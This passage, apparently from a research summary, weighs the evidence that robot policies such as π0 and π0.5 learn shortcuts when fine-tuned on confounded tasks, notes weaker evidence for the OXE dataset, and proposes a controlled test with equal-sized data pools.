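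The evidence on shortcuts is strongest for policies that developers fine-tune on a few confounded tasks, where π0 and π0.5 learned shortcuts despite pretraining on large robot datasets. The evidence is weaker for OXE as a whole, because the controlled experiments used two small sub-datasets, and Xing and colleagues didn't identify which cues OXE-trained policies rely on. They point out that the developers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics largely avoided OXE in favour of data collected with some factors fixed and others varied. That fits their account, but those developers may have had other reasons. A direct test would train the same policy on two pools of equal size, one with overlapping scenes and tasks and one without.
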